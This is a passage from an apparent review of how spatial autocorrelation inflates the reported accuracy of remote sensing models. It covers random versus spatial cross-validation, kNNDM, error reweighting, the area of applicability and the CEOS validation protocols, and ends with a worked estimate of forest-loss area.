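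The result applies to one set of variables. Ploton and colleagues averaged ten years of MODIS images, which removes seasonal changes that might carry information about biomass. They also found less overfitting with linear models. They suspect that the same flaw affected two widely used maps of tropical forest carbon, which had good reported accuracy but show opposite patterns of biomass in central Africa. They could not check because the mapmakers had not released the reference data.

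### Nematodes and leaves

Global maps of soil and plant properties show a similar gap. A 2019 map of nematodes, tiny worms that live in soil, used 73 predictors and reached an R² of 0.86 in a random test. Ploton and colleagues reached 0.8 on the same data using only coordinates. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the predictors explain where nematodes live.

Ludwig, Moreno-Martinez and colleagues (2023) tested the problem on several global maps in *Assessing and improving the transferability of current global spatial prediction models*. Linnenbrink and colleagues give the results for two of them. For nematode abundance, R² was 0.46 in the random test and 0.19 in the spatial test. For specific leaf area (leaf area divided by dry weight), R² was 0.62 in the random test and 0.30 in the spatial test. The random-test score for nematodes is well below the original map's 0.86, so the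 modelling or scoring must have differed, and only the two scores within each pair are comparable.

*Global maps from local data* (2022), an earlier conference abstract by the same group, reported a partial remedy. The group rebuilt three global maps using only the predictors that helped in spatial prediction. The models then transferred better to new regions, with no significant loss of quality where samples were dense. This fits the finding from central Africa, because a model with fewer predictors has less information to identify a place with.

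### Forest types and tree species in images

Both of these studies used tables of variables, but image classifiers have the same problem. *Spatial dependence between training and test sets* (Karasiak, Dejoux and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 contest in which entrants had to predict nine land-cover classes from a time series of satellite images. The winner ignored the images and classified each pixel from the labels of the nearest training pixels, scoring between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1.

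Karasiak's group then ran a controlled test, training a random forest to separate conifers from broadleaf trees in four Sentinel-2 images of southern France, using up to 1,972 stands of each type in the department of Hérault. They tested within Hérault and also applied the full model to the neighbouring departments of Tarn and Aveyron, excluding stands there that were close enough to be correlated with the training data. Tarn and Aveyron have the same main tree species as Hérault, so the results there show how well the model works in new but similar places.

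| Test of the model trained on Hérault | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random half of the stands | 93.7% |
| One stand of each type at a time | 90.8% |
| One stand of each type at a time, with no training data within 19.7 km | 82.1% |
| Tarn | 80.4% |
| Aveyron | 82.2% |

Only the test with the 19.7-kilometre buffer predicted the accuracy in the other departments. The researchers chose that distance because pixel values were no longer correlated beyond it. The first two tests kept each stand whole, which reduced the inflation but didn't remove it, since the next stand could be just across a track.

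Splitting individual pixels at random was worse. When the researchers used only ten stands, with half of the pixels for training and half for testing, accuracy was already 97.9%, and it declined slightly as they added more stands. Normally a model trained on very little data does poorly on new cases and improves with more data. A high score from so little data therefore suggests that the test pixels are not new cases.

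In *Spatially autocorrelated training and validation samples inflate performance assessment*, Kattenborn, Schiefer and colleagues (2022) tested whether neural networks that recognise shapes and textures are less vulnerable, since an oak's branching looks much the same everywhere. They used drone images of 47 sites in Germany's Black Forest, each 100 by 100 metres, with pixels about one centimetre wide. They cut the images into tiles 2.56 metres wide and trained a network to label the tree species in each one. They then scored the same trained network on held-out tiles from the training sites and on tiles from seven sites not used in training.

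When Kattenborn's group trained on 10 sites, the score on the training sites was 27.9% too high. It was 17.7% too high with 25 sites and 14.6% with 40. Flipping the training images or changing their brightness, a common way to reduce overfitting, did not narrow the gap. Tiles within 20 metres of each other were most alike, and the closest could show parts of the same tree. Even distant tiles from one site resembled each other more than tiles from different sites did. In a review of earlier work, the group had found that more than 90% of studies using convolutional networks on remote sensing images relied on random validation.

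### Benchmarks in 2026

A small classifier that takes an embedding as input can also exploit nearby labels. *CityRep* (2026) compares 11 ways of representing places, including the Tessera and AlphaEarth embeddings, on eight prediction tasks in eight cities. The main test divides each city into a 10 by 10 grid and holds out whole blocks. The researchers repeated the test with random splits of the same size.

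Random splits raised the scores for most models and tasks and changed the ranking of the models. The inflation was largest for densely sampled targets such as population (266,183 labelled cells in London) and smaller for coarse ones such as economic output (2,977 cells). CaLLiPer and Space2Vec, which compute their embeddings from coordinates, gained a lot on the dense targets. A random split thus favours models that interpolate between neighbours, so someone using one to choose a model for an unsurveyed district could pick the wrong model.

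Location still gave some advantage after blocks were held out. For fine-particle air pollution, a baseline that used only coordinates had an average R² of 0.49 on the held-out blocks, compared with 0.40 for Tessera and 0.39 for AlphaEarth. Pollution changes gradually across a city, so a block's position is a strong predictor of its air quality even without labels from that block.

Near-copies can also enter a benchmark through video. VisDrone, a benchmark for detecting vehicles and people in drone footage, has 10,209 images from 288 video sequences, and consecutive frames are often almost identical. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (Patil, Jain and Krishnan, 2026) compared each validation image with its most similar training image, using embeddings from a general-purpose vision model. It counted pairs as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same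 direction, exceeded 0.95. Random splits produced many such pairs. Keeping each group of similar images entirely in training or validation removed 98.5% of this overlap. Part of that reduction is expected, because the study formed the groups with the same kind of similarity it used to count duplicates.

The choice of split can matter more than the choice of model. *Analemma ∞* (2026), a benchmark for models that use satellite time series, reports scores as mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this is the area that the map and labels both assign to the class, divided by the area that either assigns to it. The score averages these ratios over all classes, on a scale of 0 to 100. Scores for segmentation, where the model labels every pixel, rose by up to 23.5 points when models were tested on the split intended for classification. The best two models were only 2.8 points apart,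 and three pairs of models swapped places in the ranking. Published evaluations of these models did not always specify the split.

Readers can't easily find inflated scores by comparing papers. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found 252 cases in which at least two papers scored the same model on the same benchmark, with the same metric and type of evaluation. The scores usually agreed closely, with a median difference of 0.1 points, but they differed by at least 5 points in 47 cases and by at least 10 in 18. For example, one paper reports an mIoU of 30.1 for the CROMA model on mapping cashew plantations, and another reports 62.2.

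Corley and colleagues list different splits as one possible cause, along with different spectral bands, different decoders (the part that turns an embedding into a map) and numbers copied from papers that used another set-up. They did not establish which applies in each case. Rerunning the models on a common spatial split would settle much of this, but 39% of the papers released no model weights.

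### What a drop in the score can mean

A lower score on a spatial split shows that the random-split score overestimated the model's performance in new places. The drop can have at least two causes.

A model with a good test score may have memorised places. If the inputs identify a location, a flexible model can match a test pixel to nearby training pixels and return their label. *Limitations of machine learning in a spatial context* shows that such a model can reproduce any spatial pattern in the training data, even one unrelated to its inputs. The model may also have relied on a spurious cue that held only in the training region, such as slope in the plantation example.

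Suppose one model has memorised places and another uses slope, and both reach 95% on a random split:

| | Random split | Training region, far from any training pixel | New region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that memorised places | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Model that uses slope | 95% | 95% | 50% |

Both models get the same two scores in a study that reports only the random split and the new region. Testing at several distances, as in central Africa, separates them here because the slope cue covers the whole training region. Many cues cover a smaller area, such as haze in part of one image or a narrow strip of swath overlap, and a model that relies on one of these would also get worse with distance. In the Black Forest study, each site came from a single flight, so holding out a site removed the neighbouring trees and also the light, season and camera conditions of that flight. Any of these could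 have caused the drop.

The biomass study has stronger evidence for memorisation, because a model given only coordinates did as well as the full model. Still, two models can have equal scores for different reasons. If biomass rose with rainfall in one district and fell with it in the next, a model that learned these local relations would also do worse farther from its training data. Kattenborn and colleagues say both that the relations in the biomass model do not hold in new areas and that the model had learned the geography.

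Unfamiliar inputs can also lower a spatial score, even for a model that uses the right evidence. Ploton and colleagues limited this effect in their distance test by discarding any test pixel whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data. Most comparisons of random and spatial splits do not filter test data this way.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the model has memorised places, labels from the gaps between the clusters would help. If it relies on slope, doubling the labels across the training region would not help, because slope would still predict 95% of them correctly.

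## How should test locations be chosen, and what can a spatial test show?

A random split can test a model too close to its training data, but a spatial split can test it too far away. If most of a map lies within 60 kilometres of a field plot, testing 150 kilometres from the nearest plot will overestimate the map's error. Researchers disagree about how to set this distance, and the choice affects which shortcuts a test can detect.

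### Ways to separate test data from training data

The usual methods are forms of cross-validation. A team divides its labels into groups called folds, trains a model on all but one, and tests it on that one. It repeats this until it has tested on every fold. The methods differ in how they assign labels to folds.

A common method groups the labels into spatial blocks, using either a coarse grid or clustering by coordinates, and assigns each block entirely to training or testing. A plot just inside a test block can still be a few hundred metres from a training plot across the boundary, so some teams also discard the training data in a strip around the test block, called a buffer.

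The buffer can change how far one input appears to lead another. Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*, mapped forests in Romania's Southern Carpathians that have grown for centuries with little human disturbance. They compared Tessera's second version, AlphaEarth and conventional Sentinel features, adding each to a baseline of terrain and distance to roads. On their metric, a perfect classifier scores 1 and one without skill scores 0.21. With six spatial blocks and no buffer, Tessera scored 0.84, which was 0.08 ahead of both alternatives. With a 10-kilometre buffer, its lead shrank to 0.04 over the Sentinel features and 0.03 over AlphaEarth, and both confidence intervals included zero. The intervals are wide, so they don't rule out the original lead either. The benefit of adding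 satellite data held up better, with all three sets still adding 0.21 to 0.25 to the baseline's score.

Buffered leave-one-out validation predicts one test plot at a time, using a model trained without any data inside a set radius of that plot. Ploton and colleagues did the same with pixels in their distance test. The radius is usually a little larger than the range of the semivariogram. Each test plot needs a new model, so the method is slow for large datasets.

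Other teams hold out a whole region, such as a county or a continent, to estimate how well a model would perform in a place with no labels.

Nearest-neighbour distance matching (NNDM) picks the training data for each test plot so that the distances between test and training locations resemble those between map pixels and plots, rather than using a fixed distance. The original version leaves out one plot at a time, and a faster version, kNNDM, uses folds.

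### An example with clustered plots

Suppose a team maps forest biomass from field plots laid out in a few clusters. Plots within a cluster are 2 kilometres apart, but a typical pixel on the map is 60 kilometres from the nearest plot. If the model's typical error is 30 tonnes per hectare at 2 kilometres from the training data, 50 at 60 kilometres and 65 at 150 kilometres, its error over the map is about 50 tonnes per hectare.

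| Method | Distance from test plot to training data | Estimated error | Compared with the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 2 km | 30 | 20 too low |
| Large spatial blocks | 150 km | 65 | 15 too high |
| Buffered leave-one-out, 120 km radius | about 120 km | 60 | 10 too high |
| Folds matched to the map | about 60 km | 50 | about right |

The same methods would rank differently if the crews had spread their plots evenly, 2 kilometres apart, over the whole country. No pixel would then be more than about 1.4 kilometres from a plot. Random folds would give an estimate close to the true error, and the large blocks would give one more than twice as high as the true error.

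A single typical distance also hides a lot of variation. Some pixels are right beside a plot and others are 200 kilometres away, so kNNDM matches the whole distribution of distances. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM*, describe the procedure:

1. For each plot, measure the distance to the nearest other plot. For each map pixel, measure the distance to the nearest plot.
2. Test whether the plots are clustered, meaning that the distances between plots tend to be shorter than those from pixels to plots. If they are not, use random folds.
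3. If they are, group the plots into clusters by their coordinates. Do this many times, with numbers of clusters that range from the number of folds to the number of plots.
4. For each grouping, merge the clusters into the chosen number of folds, placing neighbouring clusters in different folds.
5. For each set of folds, compare the distances from test plots to training plots with the distances from map pixels to plots. Keep the set with the smallest difference.

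The Wasserstein statistic, W, measures the difference in the last step as the area between the two cumulative curves. This area equals the average amount the distances in one distribution would have to shift to match the other. In the example above, if every pixel were exactly 60 kilometres from a plot, W would be 58 kilometres for the random folds and 90 for the blocks.

In a two-fold example from the Iberian Peninsula, W was about 205 km with 2 clusters, 19 km with 21 and 40 km with 99. Using few clusters puts the test plots too far from the training plots, while using many small ones puts them too close, as a random split does.

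Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues tested the method on an invented variable for the peninsula, so they knew the true error of each map. They drew 100 sample points in five patterns, from strongly regular to strongly clustered, and repeated each pattern 100 times. Random folds gave reliable estimates for randomly placed points but not for clustered ones. Spatial folds generally overestimated the error. kNNDM was reasonably reliable for all five patterns, although its estimates varied more from run to run when the points were strongly clustered. In a second simulation, estimates were worse when W was larger, so a team that doesn't know the true error can treat a large W as a sign that its estimate may be unreliable.

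### The dispute over independence

The argument for large separations comes from ecology. In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) argue that test data should be independent of training data, and they recommend blocks wherever observations depend on each other. Their main concern is a hidden kind of overfitting. They imagine a lizard that spread from one island to its neighbours. That history gives the lizard's distribution a spatial pattern, and the climate has a spatial pattern too. A model given only climate data will use climate to reproduce the lizard's distribution, even if the lizard doesn't respond to climate. The model's errors may then show little spatial pattern, as was the case in central Africa in a study by Ploton and colleagues, who also argue for independence.

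Roberts and colleagues also warn that if blocks follow an environmental gradient, holding one out can remove all the cold sites or all the wet ones from the training data. The model must then predict under conditions absent from training, so the estimated error is too high for a map whose training data have no such gap. They add that few earlier studies had checked whether blocked estimates were closer to the true error.

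Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, reject the goal of independence between training and test locations. They define a map's accuracy as a property of all its pixels, like the average height of a country's population. A probability sample, in which every pixel has a known, non-zero chance of selection, estimates this accuracy without bias. Spatial autocorrelation doesn't invalidate the estimate, because the sample includes pixels near training plots and pixels far from them in the right proportions.

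Wadoux and colleagues tested the alternatives on an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, 928 by 1,642 kilometres, which they treated as the truth. They drew 500 training pixels, trained a random forest on 28 variables and compared each method's estimate of the error with the real error over the whole area. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns.

- Testing on a separate probability sample was unbiased, and its estimates varied little.
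- Random folds were nearly unbiased when the training pixels were spread evenly or at random, but too optimistic when they were clustered.
- Spatial folds and buffered leave-one-out were too pessimistic, and the buffered method severely overestimated the error for all three patterns.

The size of the buffer helps explain the last result. Following Ploton and colleagues' method, the researchers chose a radius of 350 kilometres, slightly larger than the range of autocorrelation. A circle of that radius covers about a quarter of the study area. If 500 training pixels are scattered over the area at random, the average distance from any place to the nearest one is about 28 kilometres. The buffered test therefore used pixels more than 12 times as far from the training data as a typical place on the map.

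Wadoux and colleagues conclude that spatial cross-validation has two conflicting aims, to make test data independent and to avoid testing the model on unfamiliar conditions. They see a probability sample as the only proper solution. They also criticise Ploton's group for claiming to validate a model while measuring the accuracy of a map, and ask what validating a model would mean.

In the plantation example, a probability sample of the training region would correctly rank the slope model above the canopy model, although slope stops being a useful cue at the border. So an unbiased estimate of map accuracy may not reveal a shortcut if the cue holds throughout the mapped area.

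### The 2026 simulation

In May 2026, Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with four sampling patterns instead of three. Depending on the pattern, the training points were spread at random, left some areas uncovered, formed clusters, or all lay outside the region to be mapped. They ran each pattern 100 times and compared the error estimates from random folds, spatial blocks, kNNDM and a separate probability sample with the true error.

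As in the earlier experiment, spatial blocks severely overestimated the error when the training points were randomly or nearly randomly spread, and random folds failed when the points were clustered. kNNDM gave reliable estimates for every pattern except the one in which the model was applied to a new region, where even spatial blocks and kNNDM underestimated the error. All the labels came from outside that region, so no way of dividing them could reproduce its conditions.

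The researchers argue that random and spatial folds are not the only options, since most maps fall between filling small gaps and predicting a new region. They recommend methods that adapt to the area being mapped, and they agree with Wadoux and colleagues that only a probability sample gives an unbiased estimate. They don't cover models built for explanation, which they expect to need tests that deliberately force a model into new conditions. Searching for shortcuts is closer to explanation than to mapping, so kNNDM is a good way to estimate a map's error but may not be the best way to find a shortcut.

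### Reweighting the errors

Another approach keeps all the test errors but gives them different weights. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, describe each test prediction by its environmental conditions and distance from the training data, then choose weights so that the weighted test set has the same mix of distances and conditions as the map.

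For example, a model might have an average error of 30 within 30 kilometres of a plot and 50 farther away. If 80% of the test points are near a plot, the unweighted average is 34. If only 20% of the map is that near, the weighted average is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 50 = 46. Weighting works only if the test set contains some distant points, so Brenning and Suesse create them with buffers of different sizes. They suggest keeping at least about 80% of the training data for each buffer size, because a model trained on much less would do worse for that reason alone. In their simulations, weighting removed most of the bias as long as the test points covered the conditions on the map.

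Labelled land can differ from the rest of the mapped area in ways other than distance. In *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when field teams skip certain kinds of land. They used five European regions where farmers declare the crop on every parcel, so they knew each model's true performance. They simulated six documented habits of field teams, such as favouring large parcels or working only in a pilot region, and trained models on AlphaEarth embeddings to separate the most common crop from the others. They scored the models with macro-F1, which balances missed fields against false alarms, gives each class equal weight and is 1 for a perfect map.

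The table shows how much each method overestimated the true score under the most problematic practice in each region. Negative values are underestimates.

| Region | Random folds | 5 km blocks | kNNDM, matched on embeddings | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goriška, Slovenia | 0.192 | 0.181 | 0.144 | 0.065 |
| Vaucluse, France | 0.170 | 0.166 | 0.140 | 0.065 |
| Hérault, France | 0.119 | 0.115 | 0.110 | 0.002 |
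| Bouches-du-Rhône, France | 0.111 | 0.031 | −0.080 | 0.048 |
| Osnabrück, Germany | 0.026 | 0.010 | −0.023 | 0.001 |

Blocks barely helped in the three regions with the largest errors. In Goriška, the simulated team favoured large parcels. Blocks changed which large parcels were in each fold, but could not add the small ones the team had skipped. The researchers chose these regions because they expected large gaps, so the figures are towards the upper end. The habit of labelling fields near roads did not cause a problem, changing the score by at most 0.02 in any of the five regions.

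For the weighted estimate, Zaytar and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell labelled parcels from parcels drawn at random across the region. Each labelled parcel gets a weight of (1 − *q*) / *q*, where *q* is the classifier's probability that the parcel is in the labelled set. A parcel that resembles many other labelled parcels might have *q* = 0.8 and a weight of 0.25, while one that resembles land the team mostly skipped might have *q* = 0.2 and a weight of 4. The method in the table also uses the crop model's predictions on unlabelled parcels, but weighting alone did almost as well.

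Weighting can't account for conditions that have no labels, and it becomes unstable when conditions have only a few. The group also studied a Kenyan dataset of photos from helmet-mounted cameras. The macro-F1 was 0.93 with random folds, 0.76 with 5-kilometre blocks and 0.61 with weighting. A few labels carried so much of the weight that the full set of 2,478 was equivalent to about 20 equally weighted labels, and the 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 0.82.

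### The area of applicability

A single error estimate doesn't show where on the map it holds. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space*, proposed marking the area of applicability, where the cross-validation error should hold on average. They calculate it in five steps:

1. Put every input on the same scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each input by its importance in the trained model, so that inputs the model relies on count for more.
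3. For each pixel, find the distance to the most similar training point. The distance is the ordinary straight-line kind, but between input values instead of places.
4. Divide this by the average distance between all pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index, which is 0 for a pixel identical to a training point and above 1 for one that differs from all of them by more than the average pair does.
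5. Calculate the same index for every training point, using only points from other folds. Set a threshold from these values, and exclude any pixel above it.

Meyer and Pebesma first set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training values. According to *waywiser* (2023), a software package for checking spatial models, their version published in 2021 uses the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles were 0.1 and 0.3, the threshold would be 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

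Across 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, with the 95th percentile as the threshold, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error almost exactly on average, and the error outside was much higher. In one detailed case, the typical error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside, compared with a cross-validation estimate of 0.08.

A model's area of applicability depends on the folds used to validate it. Meyer and Pebesma trained a model on clustered points and validated it both with random folds and with whole clusters held out. The random folds gave an error of 0.021 and a small area, where the true error was 0.024. The held-out clusters gave an error of 0.039 and a much larger area, where the true error was 0.043. Each estimate was roughly right within its own area, so the low error from random folds is misleading when applied to the whole map.

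One weakness is that a single unusual training point can make a pixel look similar to the training data. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes an additional measure, the local data point density, which counts the training points within the threshold of each pixel.

A shortcut can also make the method miss a problem, because the importance weights come from the model itself. Suppose the plantation model has two inputs, slope and canopy, each scaled to −1 or +1. In the training region, ignoring the few exceptions, plantations are on flat land and have planted rows (−1, −1), while natural forests are on steep land and have an irregular canopy (+1, +1). In the new region, the model is applied to natural forest on flat land (−1, +1). The table compares a model that relies mostly on slope with one that uses both inputs equally.

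| Weights (slope, canopy) | Distance to nearest training point | Average distance between training points | Dissimilarity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 2 | about 10 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | about 1.4 | 1.4 |

The threshold in Meyer and Pebesma's detailed case was 0.59. With a similar threshold, the flat forest would be outside the balanced model's area of applicability but well inside the slope model's. The slope model gets that forest wrong, but its low weight on canopy makes the difference in canopy look unimportant.

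The method also can't detect concept shift, such as a change in the definition of forest across a border, or differences in something the inputs don't measure. Conversely, a model may still predict an unfamiliar pixel correctly. Meyer and Pebesma simulated variables that depended entirely on the available inputs, and they expect the index to track errors less closely when the inputs are weak predictors. A later section covers estimates of applicability from sparse-autoencoder features.

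### Moving embeddings to another region

Region hold-outs have given mixed results for current embeddings. In *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping*, Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026) first trained models on four US counties and tested them on a fifth. They then transferred models between the United States and India, using the three crops both regions share (maize, rice and wheat). They compared AlphaEarth with simple measures of how green a field becomes and when, and with a smooth curve fitted to the field's seasonal cycle.

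| Inputs to a random forest | Held-out US county | Trained in US, tested in India | Trained in India, tested in US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth embeddings | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Greenness measures | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Seasonal curve | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

These are macro-F1 scores, and the county test used four crops instead of three, so only the order within each column is directly comparable. AlphaEarth was far ahead in unseen US counties but far behind on another continent. In a detailed run, the model trained in the United States labelled 96% of the Indian fields as maize, and the one trained in India labelled every US field as wheat.

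Putting both regions on the same scale did not help the embeddings, and neither did correcting for their different mix of crops, but fifty labelled fields per class from the target region did. A model trained on those fields alone scored 0.64 in India and 0.97 in the United States. Adding training data from the other continent lowered the scores to 0.50 and 0.92.

This result suggests that the model had learned relations that don't hold on the other continent, but several other things changed along with the region. The Indian crops grew from late 2020 to April 2021, and the researchers used embeddings for calendar year 2021, which miss the first part of that season. They also averaged the embeddings over a 2.56-hectare square around each Indian field. The median field covers 0.147 hectares, about 6% of that square, so most of the average came from its surroundings. Scores in India ranged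 from 0.10 to 0.35 depending on the classifier.

The same study shows how misleading random folds can be. A classifier that received only the name of the county, with no satellite data, scored 0.71 on the three crops in the United States, because nearly all the rice fields were in one Mississippi county and nearly all the wheat fields were in one Kansas county.

*Harvesting AlphaEarth* found a similar problem with crop yields. Its main score is a version of R² that is zero for a model that does as well as always predicting the average, and negative for one that does worse. For county corn yields in the US Corn Belt, random forests scored 0.78 with AlphaEarth and 0.79 with conventional satellite and climate data when the researchers held out groups of counties by state and year. When they trained on the eastern part of the Corn Belt and tested on the western part, the scores were 0.02 with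 AlphaEarth and 0.66 with conventional data. In the opposite direction, they were 0.51 and 0.60. For soybean yields, a model trained on AlphaEarth embeddings in the United States scored −2.13 in Argentina, compared with 0.27 for conventional data.

AlphaEarth transferred about as well as conventional data for cover crops, which farmers plant to protect the soil between harvests. The researchers suggest that the gap on other tasks arises because the embeddings carry too much fixed regional information from training sources such as gravity fields and Wikipedia text, but they did not test this by removing any source.

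### Which cues a spatial test can detect

A spatial test can detect a cue only if the cue works in the training folds and fails in the test fold. For the plantation model, the result depends on how far the cue extends:

| Cue that the model relies on | Random folds | Blocks within the training region | Held-out region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze over plantations in one image | High score | Score drops | Score drops |
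| Flat land, linked to plantations only in the training region | High score | High score | Score drops |
| A labelling habit shared by every region | High score | High score | High score |

The US county tests fit the middle row. Whatever the AlphaEarth model used to tell crops apart worked in every held-out county, and the weakness appeared only in India.

The Kenyan camera data illustrate the last row. Each photo supplied two labels about 20 metres apart, a crop label for the field in the picture and a non-crop label for the camera's position on the road. Every non-crop label was therefore on a road, while trees covered 44% of the region to be mapped. A classifier could score well by learning to tell roads from fields without learning what a forest looks like. Zaytar and colleagues did not test whether their classifier did this. Splitting the data into blocks would not have exposed this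 shortcut, because every block contained the same pairing of roads and fields.

Roberts and colleagues also recommend dividing data by time or by group where observations depend on each other in those ways. A team can do the same with a suspected cue. If it suspects that a model relies on the January 2022 change in Sentinel-2 processing, it can train on images from before the change and test on later ones. If it suspects the satellite's viewing direction, it can hold out one direction. Both sides of the division need labels of each class. The Kenyan data has no non-crop labels away from roads, so someone would have to collect them before a team could divide the data by distance from roads.

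## What do remote sensing validation standards require, and would they catch a shortcut?

The tests described so far split labels that a team already has. International standards for satellite maps call for new labels, which interpreters or field crews collect at locations drawn at random from the whole mapped area. Such a sample measures a map's errors whatever their cause, so it can reveal errors from a shortcut that nobody suspected. It gives weaker evidence about small areas and later years.

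### The CEOS validation stages

Space agencies coordinate their missions and data through the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS). Its Land Product Validation subgroup, founded in 2000, writes the standards for checking satellite maps of the land. Volunteer experts lead its 12 focus areas, which include land cover, biomass and soil moisture. On the subgroup's website, CEOS grades products by how thoroughly someone has checked them:

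| Stage | Evidence | Variables at this stage include |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the product counts as a beta version | – |
| 1 | Comparison with reference data at a few places, typically fewer than 30 | Snow |
| 2 | Comparison at typically more than 30 places and times, checks of consistency, peer-reviewed results | Biomass, phenology |
| 3 | As stage 2, with well-quantified uncertainties for global conditions and agreed good practice | Burned area, land surface temperature |
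| 4 | As stage 3, with regular updates for new versions and years | Land cover, soil moisture |

The last column shows the highest stage that any product has reached, so it describes the best land cover maps, not typical ones. The subgroup's current protocol, *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025), lists 12 recent global land cover maps. Only two are fully at stage 4, and only three have fully available reference data. The protocol's description of stage 3 calls for a probability sample of reference points. GLC-FCS30 is rated stage 3 even though its points come from a mix of existing datasets and are not a probability sample, so a user can't rely on the rating alone.

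### What the land cover protocol requires

The protocol replaced one from 2006, and the CEOS working group on validation endorsed version 1.1 in November 2025. In its work plan, the subgroup aimed for endorsement by the whole committee in the second quarter of 2026 and acknowledged that awareness of its new protocols was still limited (CEOS, 2026).

The main recommendation is a probability sample with design-based inference, which treats the map and the land as fixed. Each pixel is either right or wrong, and only the selection of pixels is random. Spatial autocorrelation is therefore not a problem, as Wadoux and colleagues also argued, and sample points don't need to be spaced apart. Discarding points because they are close together would do harm, since the remaining pixels would no longer have known chances of selection.

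For the same reason, Tyukavina and colleagues see no need to keep reference points away from training locations. Those locations are part of the map, so a sample that avoids them represents only the rest of it. The exception is when training and validation labels come from the same clusters, such as the same field surveys. Each cluster should then be used for either training or validation, not both.

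The reference labels must be higher quality than the map and independent of it. Ideally, the interpreters are not the mapmakers and don't know what the map shows at each point. Held-back training labels get the lowest of three grades for independence, even if the training set is a probability sample, because errors in those labels are likely to recur in the map.

Tyukavina and colleagues regard cross-validation as useful for choosing and tuning a model, but state that it "is NOT a map (product) accuracy assessment". They also say that a classifier's confidence shows where the classes are hard to separate in the training data, not where the map is wrong. A model that relies on a strong shortcut could be confident where the shortcut fails.

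They also warn that AI makes maps quicker and easier to produce, which could leave users with many maps that look good but have not been rigorously checked. They call a map without an accuracy assessment an untested hypothesis and recommend reserving at least 30% of a mapping budget for validation.

Sialelli and colleagues raise the same concern about unvalidated maps in their 2026 map-making guide. The failures they see most often are mismatches between steps of the work, such as splitting training and test data by Sentinel-2 tile. Roughly a third of a tile's area also lies in neighbouring tiles, so the same ground can end up on both sides of the split.

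WorldCereal's developers checked their cropland map against a probability sample, while ECHOSAT's developers checked their canopy height map against their own test set. By the CEOS definition, ECHOSAT's check is a test of a model. However, the CEOS protocol mainly covers maps with discrete classes, and its editors concede that maps of continuous quantities, such as canopy height, are harder to validate.

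Sialelli and colleagues advise keeping validation regions out of the training data, which tests how well a model performs where it has no local labels. This is compatible with the CEOS advice to use a probability sample, which measures the accuracy of the finished map.

### A worked estimate of forest loss

A probability sample can also be used to correct the area of each class. Adding up the pixels that a map assigns to a class gives a biased area, because false detections and missed cases rarely cancel out. *Accuracy and Area Estimation* (Olofsson, 2025) describes how to estimate the area from the reference labels instead, using the map only to organise the sample. The result is often called an error-adjusted area.

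Suppose a map covers 1,000,000 hectares and shows 20,000 hectares of forest loss. A team divides it into two strata, or non-overlapping groups, one containing the mapped loss and the other everything else. The team draws 200 random points from the first stratum and 800 from the second. Interpreters find real loss at 160 of the 200 and at 4 of the 800.

The estimated share of the area with real loss is

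p = Σ Wₕ · pₕ

where Wₕ is stratum *h*'s share of the map and pₕ is the share of its points with real loss. Here p = 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0209, or 20,900 hectares. The standard error is

SE = √( Σ Wₕ² · pₕ(1 − pₕ) / (nₕ − 1) )

where nₕ is the number of points in the stratum. This gives 0.0025, or about 2,500 hectares. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, so the estimate is 20,900 ± 4,900 hectares.

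The same numbers give an error matrix, in hectares:

| | Real loss | No real loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped as loss | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Mapped as no loss | 4,900 | 975,100 | 980,000 |
| Total | 20,900 | 979,100 | 1,000,000 |

Three accuracy measures follow from it:

- Overall accuracy is the correct area divided by the whole: (16,000 + 975,100) / 1,000,000 = 99.1%.
- User's accuracy is the share of mapped loss that is real: 16,000 / 20,000 = 80%.
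- Producer's accuracy is the share of real loss that the map finds: 16,000 / 20,900 = 77%. The map therefore misses 23% of the loss.

Overall accuracy is almost meaningless here, since a map showing no loss would score 97.9%. The mapped area isn't much better as a check, because 4,000 hectares of false loss nearly offset 4,900 hectares of missed loss, leaving it only 900 hectares below the estimate.

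The weights also matter because the team deliberately oversampled mapped loss, which makes missed loss look far rarer in the raw counts than it is. Real loss occurred at 164 of the 1,000 points, which without weights would suggest 164,000 hectares of loss. The map detected loss at 160 of those points, so it would appear to detect 98% of real loss.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the four missed points. Each represents 980,000 / 800 = 1,225 hectares, so one more or one fewer would shift the estimate by that much. A point in the mapped loss represents 100 hectares. The interval for the share of loss that the map misses is also wide, from about 6% to 41%.

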